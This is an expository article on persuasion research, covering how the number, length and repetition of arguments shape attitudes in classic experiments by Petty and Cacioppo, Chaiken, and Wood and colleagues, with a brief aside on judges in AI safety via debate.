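# How the number and repetition of arguments affect persuasion and judgement

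## Two ways a message can persuade

Social psychologists define persuasion as a change in a person's attitude that comes from exposure to a message. They have studied it for most of a century, and some of them study what happens when a speaker gives nine reasons instead of three, or makes the same point twice. Someone who hears more good reasons for a proposal should think better of it. But people can also notice that a list of reasons is long and be just as convinced without reading any of it carefully. Psychologists have spent more than forty years trying to tell these two cases apart. Researchers have recently taken up the same problem with language models, which can produce claims faster than any reader can check them.

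### What "more" can mean

An argument is a reason that someone offers for a position, and two arguments are different if they give different reasons. Persuasion experiments often use the proposal that a university should require its students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they graduate. One argument for this proposal is that the exam raises grades. Another is that graduates who have taken it start on higher salaries.

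A claim is a single assertion, which may or may not support an argument. One argument usually contains several claims. For example, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo used a version of an argument from grades that appears in full in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a Dutch analysis of their test material. It runs roughly as follows: a national board studied the exam at Duke University for five years; average grades there rose by 31 percent; they rose by only 8 percent at comparable universities without the exam; the exam pushes students to work harder and staff to teach better; other universities could expect the same benefit. This one argument contains about five claims. Some, such as the 31 percent rise, are fact-checkable, meaning that someone could in principle verify them against evidence. The forecast for other universities is much less fact-checkable. Researchers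 who study AI persuaders count fact-checkable claims, so their totals can rise while the number of distinct reasons stays the same.

A message can also be made longer without adding arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, gave every reader three arguments against strong environmental protection and varied the arguments' quality and length separately. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80, with essentially the same information in both. People who rated the arguments beforehand found the two versions about equally strong.

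Finally, a speaker can repeat a statement. Repetition adds no new reason or claim, but it can still have an effect, because people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before (the illusory truth effect).

Few experiments separate the effects of a message's reasons, claims and length. A message with nine arguments normally has more claims and more words than a message with three, so when it persuades better, any of these differences could be the cause.

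### What the experiments measure

Most of the older experiments measure attitudes. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, which can be positive, negative or neutral. Researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people about them. In an experiment on the exam proposal, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had students rate comprehensive exams on four nine-point scales (good to bad, beneficial to harmful and so on) and then mark, from 1 to 11, how much they agreed with the proposal. The researchers averaged the answers into one score. They also asked 18 students who had heard no message, as a baseline.

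Studies use different scales, so researchers compare them by dividing the difference between two conditions' average scores by the spread of the scores. The result is an effect size, written g or d. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In truth-rating studies, participants instead read a statement and mark how true or false it seems. In a third kind of study, a judge (a person or model) reads or hears both sides of a dispute and decides which is right.

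The choice of measure limits what a result can mean. A researcher who already knows the answer can mark a truth rating or a choice of winner as right or wrong, but not a rating of how good an exam policy is. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the book that sets out their theory, Petty and Cacioppo write that people want to hold correct attitudes, but that no attitude is correct in an absolute sense, and that people judge their own attitudes by standards that vary with the person and the situation. So a student who moves from 4 to 7 on the agreement scale after reading nine arguments has not made a factual mistake. But her rating doesn't show whether she learned something useful about exams or was just impressed by the number of arguments.

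Careful reading doesn't guarantee true beliefs in these studies either. Petty and Cacioppo say that an experimenter can make up the information a strong argument needs, so a reader who weighs the argument carefully and agrees with it may well end up with a false belief about, for example, a university's grades.

### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, persuasion research had produced many conflicting findings. Nearly every variable studied, even the speaker's expertise, increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others and reduced it in the rest. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that much of this inconsistency comes from how hard the audience is thinking. Their theory is called the elaboration likelihood model (ELM).

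Elaboration is how carefully a person thinks about the arguments in a message. It ranges from no thought about them to close scrutiny of every one and a considered view of how each fits with what the person already knows. How much a person elaborates depends on motivation and ability. Researchers usually change motivation in the laboratory through involvement, which is how much the issue matters personally to the reader. Ability depends on things like distraction, prior knowledge and how easy the message is to understand. Close scrutiny requires both motivation and ability, so a reader who cares a lot but cannot follow the subject will not scrutinize the arguments closely, and neither will an expert who does not care.

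Near the top of the continuum, people who change their minds do so because of the merits of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. Near the bottom, people take the peripheral route and respond to a peripheral cue, which is a feature of the message or its source that persuades without scrutiny of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the two routes with a proposed tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new rules. Another favours the plan because the Secretary of the Treasury seems credible.

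Petty and Cacioppo set the theory out in seven postulates, three of which matter for the number of arguments. Under one of them, a variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much people think and in which direction. The same feature can play different roles for different readers. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple on horseback in the mountains and lists twenty reasons why the brand is best. Smokers over fifty, worried about their health, might read the reasons and come to prefer the brand if these make a good case on tar content. For teenagers who do not smoke, the same list might serve as a cue, and they might briefly warm to the brand because it seems to have a lot going for it.

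According to another postulate, cues matter more as motivation or ability falls and less as scrutiny rises. The shift is a matter of degree, so an attentive reader may still be influenced by an expert's name or a long list.

The last of the three is that attitude change that comes from scrutiny should last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counter-arguments better than change that comes from a cue. The reasoning is that someone who evaluates arguments repeatedly draws on what she already knows and connects the new attitude to it, whereas someone who relies on a cue may consult that knowledge once, or not at all. A persuader who relies on cues therefore has to keep reminding the audience, as advertisers do.

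Petty and Cacioppo's diagram of the ELM lists "number of arguments" as a peripheral cue, alongside attractive and expert sources. In 1984 they tested this idea with messages of three and nine arguments. The diagram lists "repetition" separately, among the factors that affect a person's ability to process a message. In this model, hearing an argument again gives a listener another chance to think about it, which should help a good argument and expose a bad one. The ELM therefore gives no general reason to expect nine arguments heard once to have the same effect as three arguments heard three times.

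### The rule that length implies strength

Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory at about the same time. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, separated systematic processing, in which people work through and assess the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule that has served them well before, such as "statements by experts are usually true." Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, list the number of arguments among the cues that trigger these rules, and state the rule for it as "argument length equals argument strength."

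Wood and colleagues suggest that people could learn that length implies strength if the strong cases they have met tended to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones. The rule would then be reasonable in ordinary life, but a speaker could exploit it by padding.

In Chaiken's account, how much thinking a person does depends on two principles. People prefer the easier way of reaching a judgement, and they stop when they are as confident as they want to be for the occasion. When little is at stake, a glance at the length of the list may be enough. If the heuristic leaves them less confident than they want to be, they turn to the arguments, provided they are able to. The two modes can also run side by side, so that a careful reader notices the cue and then overrules it. Wood and colleagues saw something like this. Their readers rated the writer of a long message as more expert than the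 writer of a short one, yet readers who knew a fair amount about the topic did not agree with the long message any more than with the short one.

The theories overlap so much that experimenters often treat them as one, though the peripheral route is broader than Chaiken's heuristics because it also includes simple associations, such as liking an idea because it came with something pleasant. The dispute that matters for argument number is over Chaiken's 1980 experiment. She gave students either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker, and told some of them that they would discuss the topic later. Students who expected the discussion changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not the speaker was likable. The other students changed their opinions more when the speaker was likable, regardless of the number of arguments.

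Chaiken took the involved students' response as a sign of systematic reading. Petty and colleagues objected that a student can see that six arguments are more than two without thinking about any of them, so the number could have acted as a cue for the involved students too. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the uninvolved students, who should rely on cues most, ignored the number. The speaker's likability may have been a more obvious cue, and they used it instead.

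### Strong arguments, weak arguments and how to read the results

To test whether people were scrutinising a message, researchers varied the quality of its arguments and held their number constant, because people would notice the difference in quality only if they scrutinised the message. Petty and colleagues used eight arguments in each version of their exam message, drawn from a pool they had pretested by collecting people's thoughts about each argument. Arguments are classed as strong if they draw mostly favourable thoughts from people told to think carefully, and weak if they draw mostly unfavourable ones. The strong message relied on statistics and data, and the weak one on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the writer's who had taken the exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

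Strength in this sense describes how people respond to an argument. The definition has been criticized for leaving open what makes an argument good, but strength does seem to reflect more than taste. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two raters, one a lecturer in argumentation, asked standard critical questions about eighteen of the exam arguments, such as whether another explanation was plausible. About 25 percent of the answers were unfavorable for the weak arguments, compared with about 3 percent for the strong ones.

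Experimenters then vary involvement. Petty and colleagues told half of their students that the exam might begin the following year and the other half that it would begin in ten years, after they had left. They also varied the source, which was either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. An experiment that includes every combination of its variables is called a factorial experiment. The result of most interest is usually an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on the level of another.

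The figures in this table are invented. They show average agreement with the exam, on a scale from 1 to 11, among readers who saw either three or nine arguments.

| | Three arguments | Nine arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam in ten years (low involvement) | 5.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| Exam next year (high involvement) | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

Averaged over both rows, six extra arguments add 1.25 points. This average is the main effect of number, but it describes neither group well, because the increase is 2.0 points in one group and 0.5 in the other. The interaction is the difference between those two increases, 1.5 points. A pattern like this would fit the idea that inattentive readers use the number of arguments as a cue, but it would not prove it, because the extra arguments might have been weak ones that careful readers recognized as weak.

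In the real experiment, Petty and colleagues found that the effects of argument strength and source expertise both depended on when students expected the exam. Among students who expected it next year, strong arguments beat weak ones by roughly 1.1 on a standardised scale, and the expert source made hardly any difference. Among those who expected it in ten years, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3, while the expert source had an advantage of about 0.7. Both interactions were statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this large less than one time in twenty, though the interaction for the source only just met that threshold.

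Wood and colleagues first asked their 120 students to list what they knew and had done about environmental preservation, and split them into three groups by the length of the lists. The students with the shortest lists agreed significantly more with long messages than with short ones, while length had no significant effect in the other two groups. This pattern alone does not show that the groups differed from one another, and the direct test of that difference fell short of significance. The data therefore only weakly support the conclusion that length persuades people who know little about a topic but not those who know more.

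### A judge who hears more claims from one side

Wood and colleagues' least informed readers had less knowledge to check the message against, but they were probably not lazy. Petty and Cacioppo similarly argue that people who want the right answer but lack the knowledge to evaluate a message may have to rely on whatever cues they can find.

AI safety via debate deliberately puts a judge in that position. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge less capable than either of them picks the answer she thinks is true. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent. Suppose one debater makes twenty claims and the other five, and the judge has the time and knowledge to check three. What, if anything, can she conclude from the difference in number about who is right?

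## Experiments in which more arguments persuaded inattentive readers

Someone who can check only a few of a speaker's claims can still notice how many there are. The best-known evidence that the number affects opinions comes from *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984), which tried to separate two explanations of why a longer list of arguments persuades. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness* (Pozharliev, 2025), a paper on companies' social media posts, describes both explanations. Extra arguments may give people more information to consider, or they may trigger a simple rule, "the more arguments, the better."

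Both explanations predict that nine good arguments will persuade better than three, but their predictions differ when the arguments are bad. People who consider the arguments should find nine bad ones less convincing than three, because there is more to object to, while people who only count them should find nine more convincing. Petty and Cacioppo therefore varied the quality of the arguments as well as their number.

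### Three arguments against nine

The topic was again the comprehensive exam for graduating students. Participants read either three or nine arguments for it, all strong or all weak according to a pretest. Petty and Cacioppo also varied how much the issue mattered to the reader, which made eight conditions.

According to a research summary published by the Rotman School of Management, nine arguments persuaded uninvolved readers more than three did, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Involved readers found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones.

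| | Nine strong arguments instead of three | Nine weak arguments instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Low involvement | more agreement | more agreement |
| High involvement | more agreement | less agreement |

The right-hand column provides most of the evidence. The two cells on the left look the same, and either explanation could account for them. On the right, involved readers responded as people do when they recognise bad arguments. Uninvolved readers moved the other way, and it is hard to see how weighing the content could have led them to do so. The simplest explanation is that they noticed the list was long and took that as a good sign.

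Adding arguments persuaded uninvolved readers "regardless of argument strength", but this doesn't mean they thought weak arguments were as good as strong ones. Wood and colleagues point out that in the 1981 exam experiment, the readers who seemed to be relying on simple rules rated the strong message as higher in quality, though they didn't agree with it much more than with the weak one. These readers may have noticed that an argument was poor without letting that affect their opinion much.

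In Petty and Cacioppo's other experiment in the same paper, participants read three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. When the issue had little relevance to them, participants agreed more with the six-argument message than with either of the shorter ones. When it was highly relevant, the six arguments were no more persuasive than the three strong ones alone.

This comparison is closer to what a persuader does when padding a case. Adding three weak arguments to an already good case made it more convincing to uninvolved readers. Involved readers found the longer case no more convincing, but not clearly less so, although later experiments, including those in *The paradox of argument strength*, found that weak arguments can make a strong one less persuasive.

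The researchers chose the weak arguments because careful readers in a pretest disliked them, so it is not very surprising that involved readers disliked them too. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, noted that if argument strength made no difference among people thinking hard, researchers would not take this as evidence against the theory. The bottom row, for involved readers, is therefore a weaker test than it looks. The top row doesn't have this problem, because nothing in the pretest guaranteed that uninvolved readers would prefer nine weak arguments to three.

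### An attempt with arguments of middling quality

Other researchers suspected that students in such experiments were never very involved, even in the conditions meant to involve them. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared nine arguments with three and used a more tangible method to produce high involvement, letting students vote on the questions in their own final examination. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant main effect on any measure.

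I would not treat this null result as a refutation. With moderate arguments, involved readers might well have shown no effect of number, since the extra arguments would have given them roughly as much to object to as to like. Nine arguments should still have persuaded uninvolved readers more, but averaging the two groups would have halved that gain, and a small experiment can easily miss a difference of that size. Still, the three-against-nine effect did not simply reappear once somebody changed the materials and the way of involving people.

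### Arguments on both sides of a trial

Both of Petty and Cacioppo's experiments presented arguments only in favour of the exam. Ten years earlier, Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) had run a simulated jury trial and varied how many arguments participants received for each side.

Pozharliev cites this experiment in support of the idea that extra arguments persuade by giving people more information to consider. That explanation makes sense for a trial, because jurors know they have to reach a verdict and expect the lawyers' arguments to bear on it. If the prosecution offers several separate reasons to think the defendant did it and the defence offers one reason to doubt it, a juror who leans towards guilt may be adding up the evidence rather than using a rule of thumb.

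A juror who only counted arguments would lean the same way. Varying the number of arguments on each side shows whether the balance of arguments moves opinion, but it can't by itself distinguish jurors who weigh the arguments from those who count them. To do that, an experimenter needs to vary something else as well, such as by including weak arguments, as Petty and Cacioppo did, or by comparing people who can assess the case with people who can't.

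The design also makes it difficult to tell when a juror has made a mistake. The side with more arguments usually has a better case too, at least if each argument contains a new fact, and favoring that side is then sensible. Favoring it would be a mistake if the extra arguments were empty or false, or if they all restated one piece of evidence. The trial experiment is closer than the exam experiments to the situation of a judge hearing two opponents, but it doesn't settle whether she should trust the side with more arguments.

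### The same three arguments at twice the length

Wood and colleagues instead kept the number of arguments at three and varied the number of words. They reported enough figures for a reader to check how far the data support the idea of a cue.

They recruited 122 psychology students at the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee, two of whom missed the second session. In the first session, students gave their opinions on seven social issues, including preservation of the environment. For each of several issues, they then had two minutes to list facts they believed and another two to list relevant things they had done. The 39 students with fewer than four entries about preservation formed the low-knowledge group, the 40 with more than six formed the high-knowledge group, and the remaining 41 formed a middle group.

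One to two weeks later, the students read what they thought was a transcript of a campus interview. In it, a biology graduate student said he was "not very strongly in favor of preservation" and gave three reasons. In the strong version, he argued that environmental rules slow growth and raise unemployment, that preserved land would be needed to grow grain for poorer countries, and that the United States should replace foreign oil with its own coal and shale. He supported these arguments with evidence from sources like the *Wall Street Journal*.

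One argument in the weak version was that a third world war would destroy most life on the planet anyway, so no future generations would exist to enjoy the environment. Another was that industrialists oppose preservation because it costs them money. The supporting evidence included the opinion of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company in Detroit.

Each student read a transcript that was either strong or weak and either long or short. Students then rated their support for preservation on a scale from 1 (very favourable) to 15 (very unfavourable). Before reading, they had averaged 2.2, so almost everyone started out firmly in favour. Afterwards, they averaged 4.2.

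The table gives the students' average opinion after reading, adjusted for small differences in their starting opinions. Higher numbers mean that the students moved further towards the interviewee's position.

| What students could recall about the issue | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| A moderate amount | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
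| A lot | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Students who could recall little about the issue ended up, on average, about 1.5 points further along the scale after a long message than after a short one. For the students who knew most, the difference was about 0.1. The most knowledgeable students moved about 1.1 points further after strong arguments than after weak ones. The least knowledgeable tended to move further after weak arguments, but that difference was not significant.

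The largest change of opinion in the table occurred among students who knew little about the subject and read the long, weak message, an interview about nuclear war and a friend's father in Detroit. These students had few facts of their own with which to counter its arguments.

The effect of length on this group is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test. But the group had only 39 people, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.5. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, so 0.8 is probably too high.

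The overall test of whether the effect of length differed between the three groups was not significant (p < .17). A narrower test, for a steady decline in the effect of length from the least to the most knowledgeable group, gave p < .10. The evidence for the matching interaction with argument quality was slightly stronger, as the overall test just missed significance and the test for a steady trend was significant. The averages fit the theory very closely, but the experiment was too small to rule out that this is partly due to chance.

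#### Were these readers inattentive?

The students with little knowledge did not skim the messages. When asked to summarize the interviewee's arguments, they got 2.5 out of three right on average, compared with 2.7 for the most knowledgeable group. They also noticed the difference in quality, rating the strong messages about 10.5 out of 15 for validity and the weak messages about 6.4. The validity rating was the average of four questions, such as how strong and how convincing the arguments were.

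These students had read the arguments, remembered them and seen that the weak ones were weak, yet their opinions followed the length of the message more than its quality. Wood and colleagues suggest that the students could spot superficial signs of quality, like statistics or a reputable source, but were not confident enough in that judgement to act on it. Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved readers, by contrast, may not have cared enough to look closely. Wood's group is more like a student described in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, who sits an exam without knowing the material. He reads every question, then falls back on general rules about exams, like "the answer is seldom A."

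Students who know little about an issue may also care little about it, so the results might reflect involvement rather than knowledge. In pretesting, students who could list more about the environment also rated the issue as more involving, with a fairly strong correlation of .51. Wood and colleagues argue that involvement probably works by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, which would make knowledge the more immediate cause. They also checked whether they had just picked out students who were generally easier or harder to persuade. The number of things students listed about a different topic, psychological research, did not predict how much they changed their minds about preservation.

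#### How length did its work

The ratings offer surprisingly little support for the usual explanation, that people think a longer case is a stronger one. Length had no significant effect on how valid students thought the message was, even among those who knew least.

Students rated the interviewee as more expert after long messages, but the averages suggest that almost all of this increase came from students who knew more. Among those who knew little, he scored 10.73 for expertise after the long strong message and 10.74 after the short strong one, and the scores for the two weak versions were also close (8.29 and 8.36). Among the most knowledgeable students, length raised his score by 1.6 points when his arguments were strong and 2.8 when they were weak. Yet length changed opinions only among the students whose ratings of his expertise it barely affected. The difference between the groups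 in expertise ratings was not significant, so it may be due to chance. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that length persuades uninformed readers by making the speaker look knowledgeable.

The thoughts the students reported don't fill the gap. After reading, they had two and a half minutes to list what had gone through their minds, and two coders sorted the thoughts into those about the content ("I didn't believe his claims about unemployment"), the message as a whole ("His ideas were OK") and the speaker ("The guy was a jerk"). Students who knew more listed more thoughts about content, as one would expect if they were assessing the arguments. Students who knew little listed more thoughts about the message as a whole than the middle group did, and somewhat more than the most knowledgeable group, though that last difference was not significant. But they listed no more of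 these thoughts about long messages than about short ones. In the low-knowledge group, positive thoughts about the message as a whole went with greater opinion change, but the correlation was .27, which could be due to chance in a group that size.

The effect of length on opinions remains, but the experiment is stronger evidence that length swayed uninformed readers than of why it did. People may be unable to report the rule they are using, so it never shows up in their ratings. Or the extra detail in the long version, which Wood and colleagues acknowledge, may have given uninformed students a fuller picture of the interviewee's position and made it easier to agree with.

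The researchers in the Rotman School of Management summary proposed that people may see a source who gives many arguments as both more expert, which helps persuasion, and more biased, which hurts it. If both happen at once, the two inferences could largely cancel out, and an experimenter who measured only agreement would see little or no effect from the number of arguments.

### What the designs can and cannot show

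In these experiments the researchers decided who read which message, and in Wood's they did it at random. Students didn't choose whether to read the long interview, so the difference in their opinions afterwards is very likely due to what they read rather than to what they already believed. For the same reason, Petty and Cacioppo can say that adding arguments caused uninvolved readers to agree more. An observational study of successful speeches could not support that conclusion, because good speakers may have more to say and also be better at saying it.

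The evidence about knowledge is weaker than the evidence about length because the researchers randomly assigned length but not knowledge. Wood's students already differed in how much they knew about the environment, and those who knew more may also have differed in other ways. The researchers' check with a second topic rules out some of those differences as explanations, but not all.

Some of the difference Petty and Cacioppo found between three and nine arguments might come from the length of the text rather than the number of arguments, since Wood and colleagues found that extra words alone can shift the opinions of uninformed readers. An experiment that held the word count fixed and split the same text into three or nine arguments would help to separate the two effects.

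Wood and colleagues used one topic and four transcripts, so anything peculiar to those transcripts, such as the strange argument about a third world war, is mixed into the result with the effects of length and quality. Testing more students would make the averages more precise but would not solve this problem. That would require more topics and more arguments, and many of these studies use the same topic, the exam proposal.

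The most serious limitation for anyone interested in judges is that readers of the exam and environment messages saw only one side. Nobody pointed out to them that three of the nine arguments made the same point in different words, or that the evidence from Detroit was hearsay. An opponent could do that, and a long list might then hurt the side that used it. But an opponent might also run out of time to answer every argument, and the list could then persuade even more than it did in these experiments. The results are compatible with either outcome.

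The question about exams has no right answer, so it is hard to call the uninvolved readers mistaken. The involved readers provide a partial substitute for a right answer, because their opinions show roughly how people respond when they read the weak arguments closely. They found nine weak arguments less persuasive than three, while the uninvolved readers found nine more persuasive. The uninvolved readers were therefore swayed by additional arguments that would probably have put them off if they had read them carefully.

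These readers were not necessarily foolish. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* quotes an earlier paper by Miller and colleagues, who argued that it may be irrational to scrutinize the many messages people receive every day, because doing so would leave no time for anything else. A student who will have left before the exam begins has little reason to read nine paragraphs about it closely.

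Wood's students read one interview once and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. The researchers had told them that reading someone else's views would make them more critical and careful about their own. The theory predicts that opinions formed from cues will fade sooner than opinions formed from arguments. If so, a long list of arguments might persuade someone during the session but lose its effect by the following week, which a measurement taken within minutes cannot show. The participants were also undergraduates, many of whom were taking part for course credit. They may be less motivated than a juror, or more used to reading arguments critically than the general public, and we can't tell from the experiments which difference matters more.

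## Experiments in which more arguments did not help, and objections to the theory

In the first experiment of Chaiken's 1980 paper, six arguments persuaded more than two only among readers who had a reason to pay attention, while the others were influenced by how likable the speaker was. Four years later, Petty and Cacioppo reported nearly the opposite, that inattentive readers agree more with a longer list.

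### Two arguments against six

Chaiken told students at the University of Massachusetts that they would discuss an assigned topic at a second session, which she did not plan to hold. Each student read an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch from semesters to trimesters. The high-involvement group read about the topic they expected to discuss, and the rest read about the other topic.

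Before giving his views, the administrator said either that he enjoyed working with undergraduates, whom he found responsible and mature, or that he did not enjoy it, because they were irresponsible and immature. He then gave either six arguments or two of those six, which Chaiken had chosen at random. She analysed the answers of 183 students. The table shows how far they moved towards the administrator's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had not read about that topic.

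| | Likable, six arguments | Likable, two arguments | Unlikable, six arguments | Unlikable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Low involvement | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Averaged over the two speakers, the involved students moved about 1.7 points further after six arguments than after two. The uninvolved students moved about 0.8 points further, but this difference was not significant. Chaiken's summary rests on that contrast between the groups. When she tested directly whether the effects of number and likability differed between the groups, neither result was close to significant (p = .24 and p = .25). She acknowledged that the differences between the groups were statistically weak.

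The reported tests imply that the number of arguments had an effect of about 0.46 standard deviations among the involved students and 0.25 among the uninvolved. Only 94 students were uninvolved, so the true effect for them could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.65. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the number of arguments mattered as much to them as to the involved students.

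Most of the effect among the involved students also comes from one condition, in which an unlikable speaker gave two arguments and hardly changed anyone's opinion. When the speaker was likable, four extra arguments increased persuasion by only 0.6 points among involved students and 1.2 among uninvolved ones.

About ten days later, an experimenter posing as a campus opinion pollster telephoned the students and asked their views again. By then, the advantage of six arguments over two was about 1.4 points among the uninvolved students and 0.9 among the involved ones, calculated from the group averages. Chaiken does not report a test of this reversal, and she had to convert the telephone answers from a five-point scale, so it may be noise. But we would not expect this result if uninvolved students had ignored the number of arguments.

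### Reconciling the two results

The range of numbers is not a very promising explanation for the difference between Chaiken's result and the 1984 one, because both experiments tripled the number of arguments. Chaiken compared two arguments with six, and Petty and Cacioppo compared three with nine. The range could explain the difference if readers respond to the absolute increase, which was four arguments in Chaiken's experiment and six in Petty and Cacioppo's.

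The number of arguments may also have been harder to notice in Chaiken's materials. Her arguments appeared in the running text of an interview, just after a passage in which the administrator praised or insulted people like the reader. Students who had read six arguments recalled only 2.8 on average. An insult is hard to miss, and a student who wants a quick way to decide may stop looking for cues after finding one.

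Chaiken's second experiment fits this explanation. She gave 80 students at the University of Toronto a speech in favour of trimesters that contained either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Students with little at stake, who thought the change might come in 1985, moved 4.7 points after the single argument and 2.2 after the five. Those who thought it might come in 1981 moved slightly, but not significantly, further after the five arguments. This time the interaction was significant. For people with little at stake, likability can outweigh a five-to-one advantage in arguments. Since Chaiken changed likability and number together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of arguments.

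The experiments also differed in how they created involvement. Petty and Cacioppo varied how soon the exam would arrive, and so how much the issue mattered to students. Chaiken's first experiment varied whether students expected to discuss the issue, and she chose topics that students considered neither important nor unimportant. Her manipulation was fairly mild, as the involved students expressed only a slightly greater desire to be well informed (0.8 points on a 15-point scale, which just missed statistical significance). Her uninvolved students may have been more attentive than Petty and Cacioppo's, who believed the exam was ten years away.

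This last difference explains little by itself, because all of Chaiken's arguments supported the speaker's position and she did not vary their quality. Six arguments should have persuaded students more than two, whether they read the arguments or only noticed how many there were. The simplest way to reconcile the results is that six did persuade the uninvolved students slightly more, but Chaiken had too few of them to detect it. Her experiment is weaker evidence that the number of arguments doesn't matter than that a vivid cue can matter more.

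### Weak arguments added to strong ones

A stronger challenge to the idea that more arguments are better comes from messages that mix strong and weak ones. In *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, Friedrich and colleagues (1996) returned to the exam proposal and, in one experiment, varied how involved readers were and how many strong and weak arguments they read. Petty and Cacioppo's theory and Chaiken's both suggest that adding weak arguments to a strong message could make it less convincing to involved readers, but the few earlier tests had given conflicting results. In Petty and Cacioppo's test, involved readers had found three strong and three weak arguments about as persuasive as the three strong ones alone.

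Friedrich and colleagues found that adding weak arguments to strong ones clearly reduced persuasion, an effect called weak-argument suppression. The thoughts they asked readers to list supported the idea that readers combine their favourable and unfavourable reactions into one overall view, so objections to the weak arguments cancel some of the approval of the strong ones.

There is more than one way to combine reactions. A reader might add them up, starting from her initial attitude and moving up for each point she likes and down for each she dislikes. Or she might average them. In the 1960s the psychologist Norman Anderson proposed an averaging rule for how people form impressions, which can be written as

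attitude = (w0·s0 + Σw·s) / (w0 + Σw)

Here s0 is the reader's attitude before the message and w0 is the weight she gives it. Each argument has a value s, the attitude it would support on its own, and a weight w, how much it counts with her. Σ means the sum over all the arguments.

If a reader starts at 5 on a scale from 1 to 11 and every weight is 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Message | Calculation | Attitude |
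|---|---|---|
| Three arguments worth 8 | (5 + 24) / 4 | 7.25 |
| Nine arguments worth 8 | (5 + 72) / 10 | 7.70 |
| Three arguments worth 8 and three worth 3 | (5 + 24 + 9) / 7 | 5.43 |

Six more good arguments add less than half a point, because the attitude can approach 8 but never pass it. Three poor arguments take away 1.82 points, most of what the three good ones had added. An extra argument raises the attitude only if its value is higher than the reader's current attitude. An argument worth 6 would raise the attitude from 5 to 5.5 if it came first, but would lower it from 7.25 to 7 if it followed three arguments worth 8.

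A mildly good argument can test whether readers add or average. Under adding, it should raise agreement whatever came before it, but under averaging it can lower agreement if the earlier arguments were stronger. An argument that draws objections can't distinguish the two rules, because both predict that it will reduce agreement.

The formula does not fully describe the older experiments. With equal weights, it predicts a large fall in persuasion when three weak arguments join three strong ones, but Petty and Cacioppo's involved readers did not show this. If a reader gave each weak argument a tenth of the weight of a strong one, she would end up at 6.95, only 0.3 below where the strong arguments alone would leave her. The formula also can't explain why uninvolved readers are persuaded more by nine weak arguments than by three. If each is worth 3, three of them leave the reader at 3.5 and nine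 leave her at 3.2. The opposite result is possible only if the number of arguments counts in the speaker's favour separately from their content.

### Top-ten lists and side effects

In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found that people who put together a presentation tend to include everything favourable they have, while people who evaluate it tend to average the items, so a mildly favourable one can lower their judgement of the whole. People designing a scholarship thought that adding a $15 book voucher to a $1,750 tuition credit would make it look more generous, but people evaluating the package thought it less generous with the voucher.

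Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, applied the same idea to arguments. They showed 34 smokers either a US National Institutes of Health list of ten reasons to quit or only its two strongest reasons. Those who read two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for those who read all ten. Participants considered the other eight reasons serious too, rating them 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.6 for the two strongest. When the researchers asked another 34 people which version would persuade more smokers, 88 percent chose the list of ten.

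In a similar study of 107 students, a county election office's ten reasons to vote produced weaker intentions to vote than the three best reasons did. A third study, about exercise, also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Students who scored high on it had stronger intentions to exercise after three reasons (5.0) than after ten (3.7). Students who scored low had slightly stronger intentions after ten, but the difference was not significant. This resembles the 1984 pattern, in which a longer list of poor arguments persuaded attentive readers less and inattentive readers more.

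These samples were small and unusual. Only about 5 to 7 percent of the students the researchers emailed completed the surveys, and the exercise result comes from 54 people. The reported tests imply effects of roughly 0.75 standard deviations on the smokers' intentions and roughly 0.4 on the voters' intentions. A larger set of experiments found a smaller effect.

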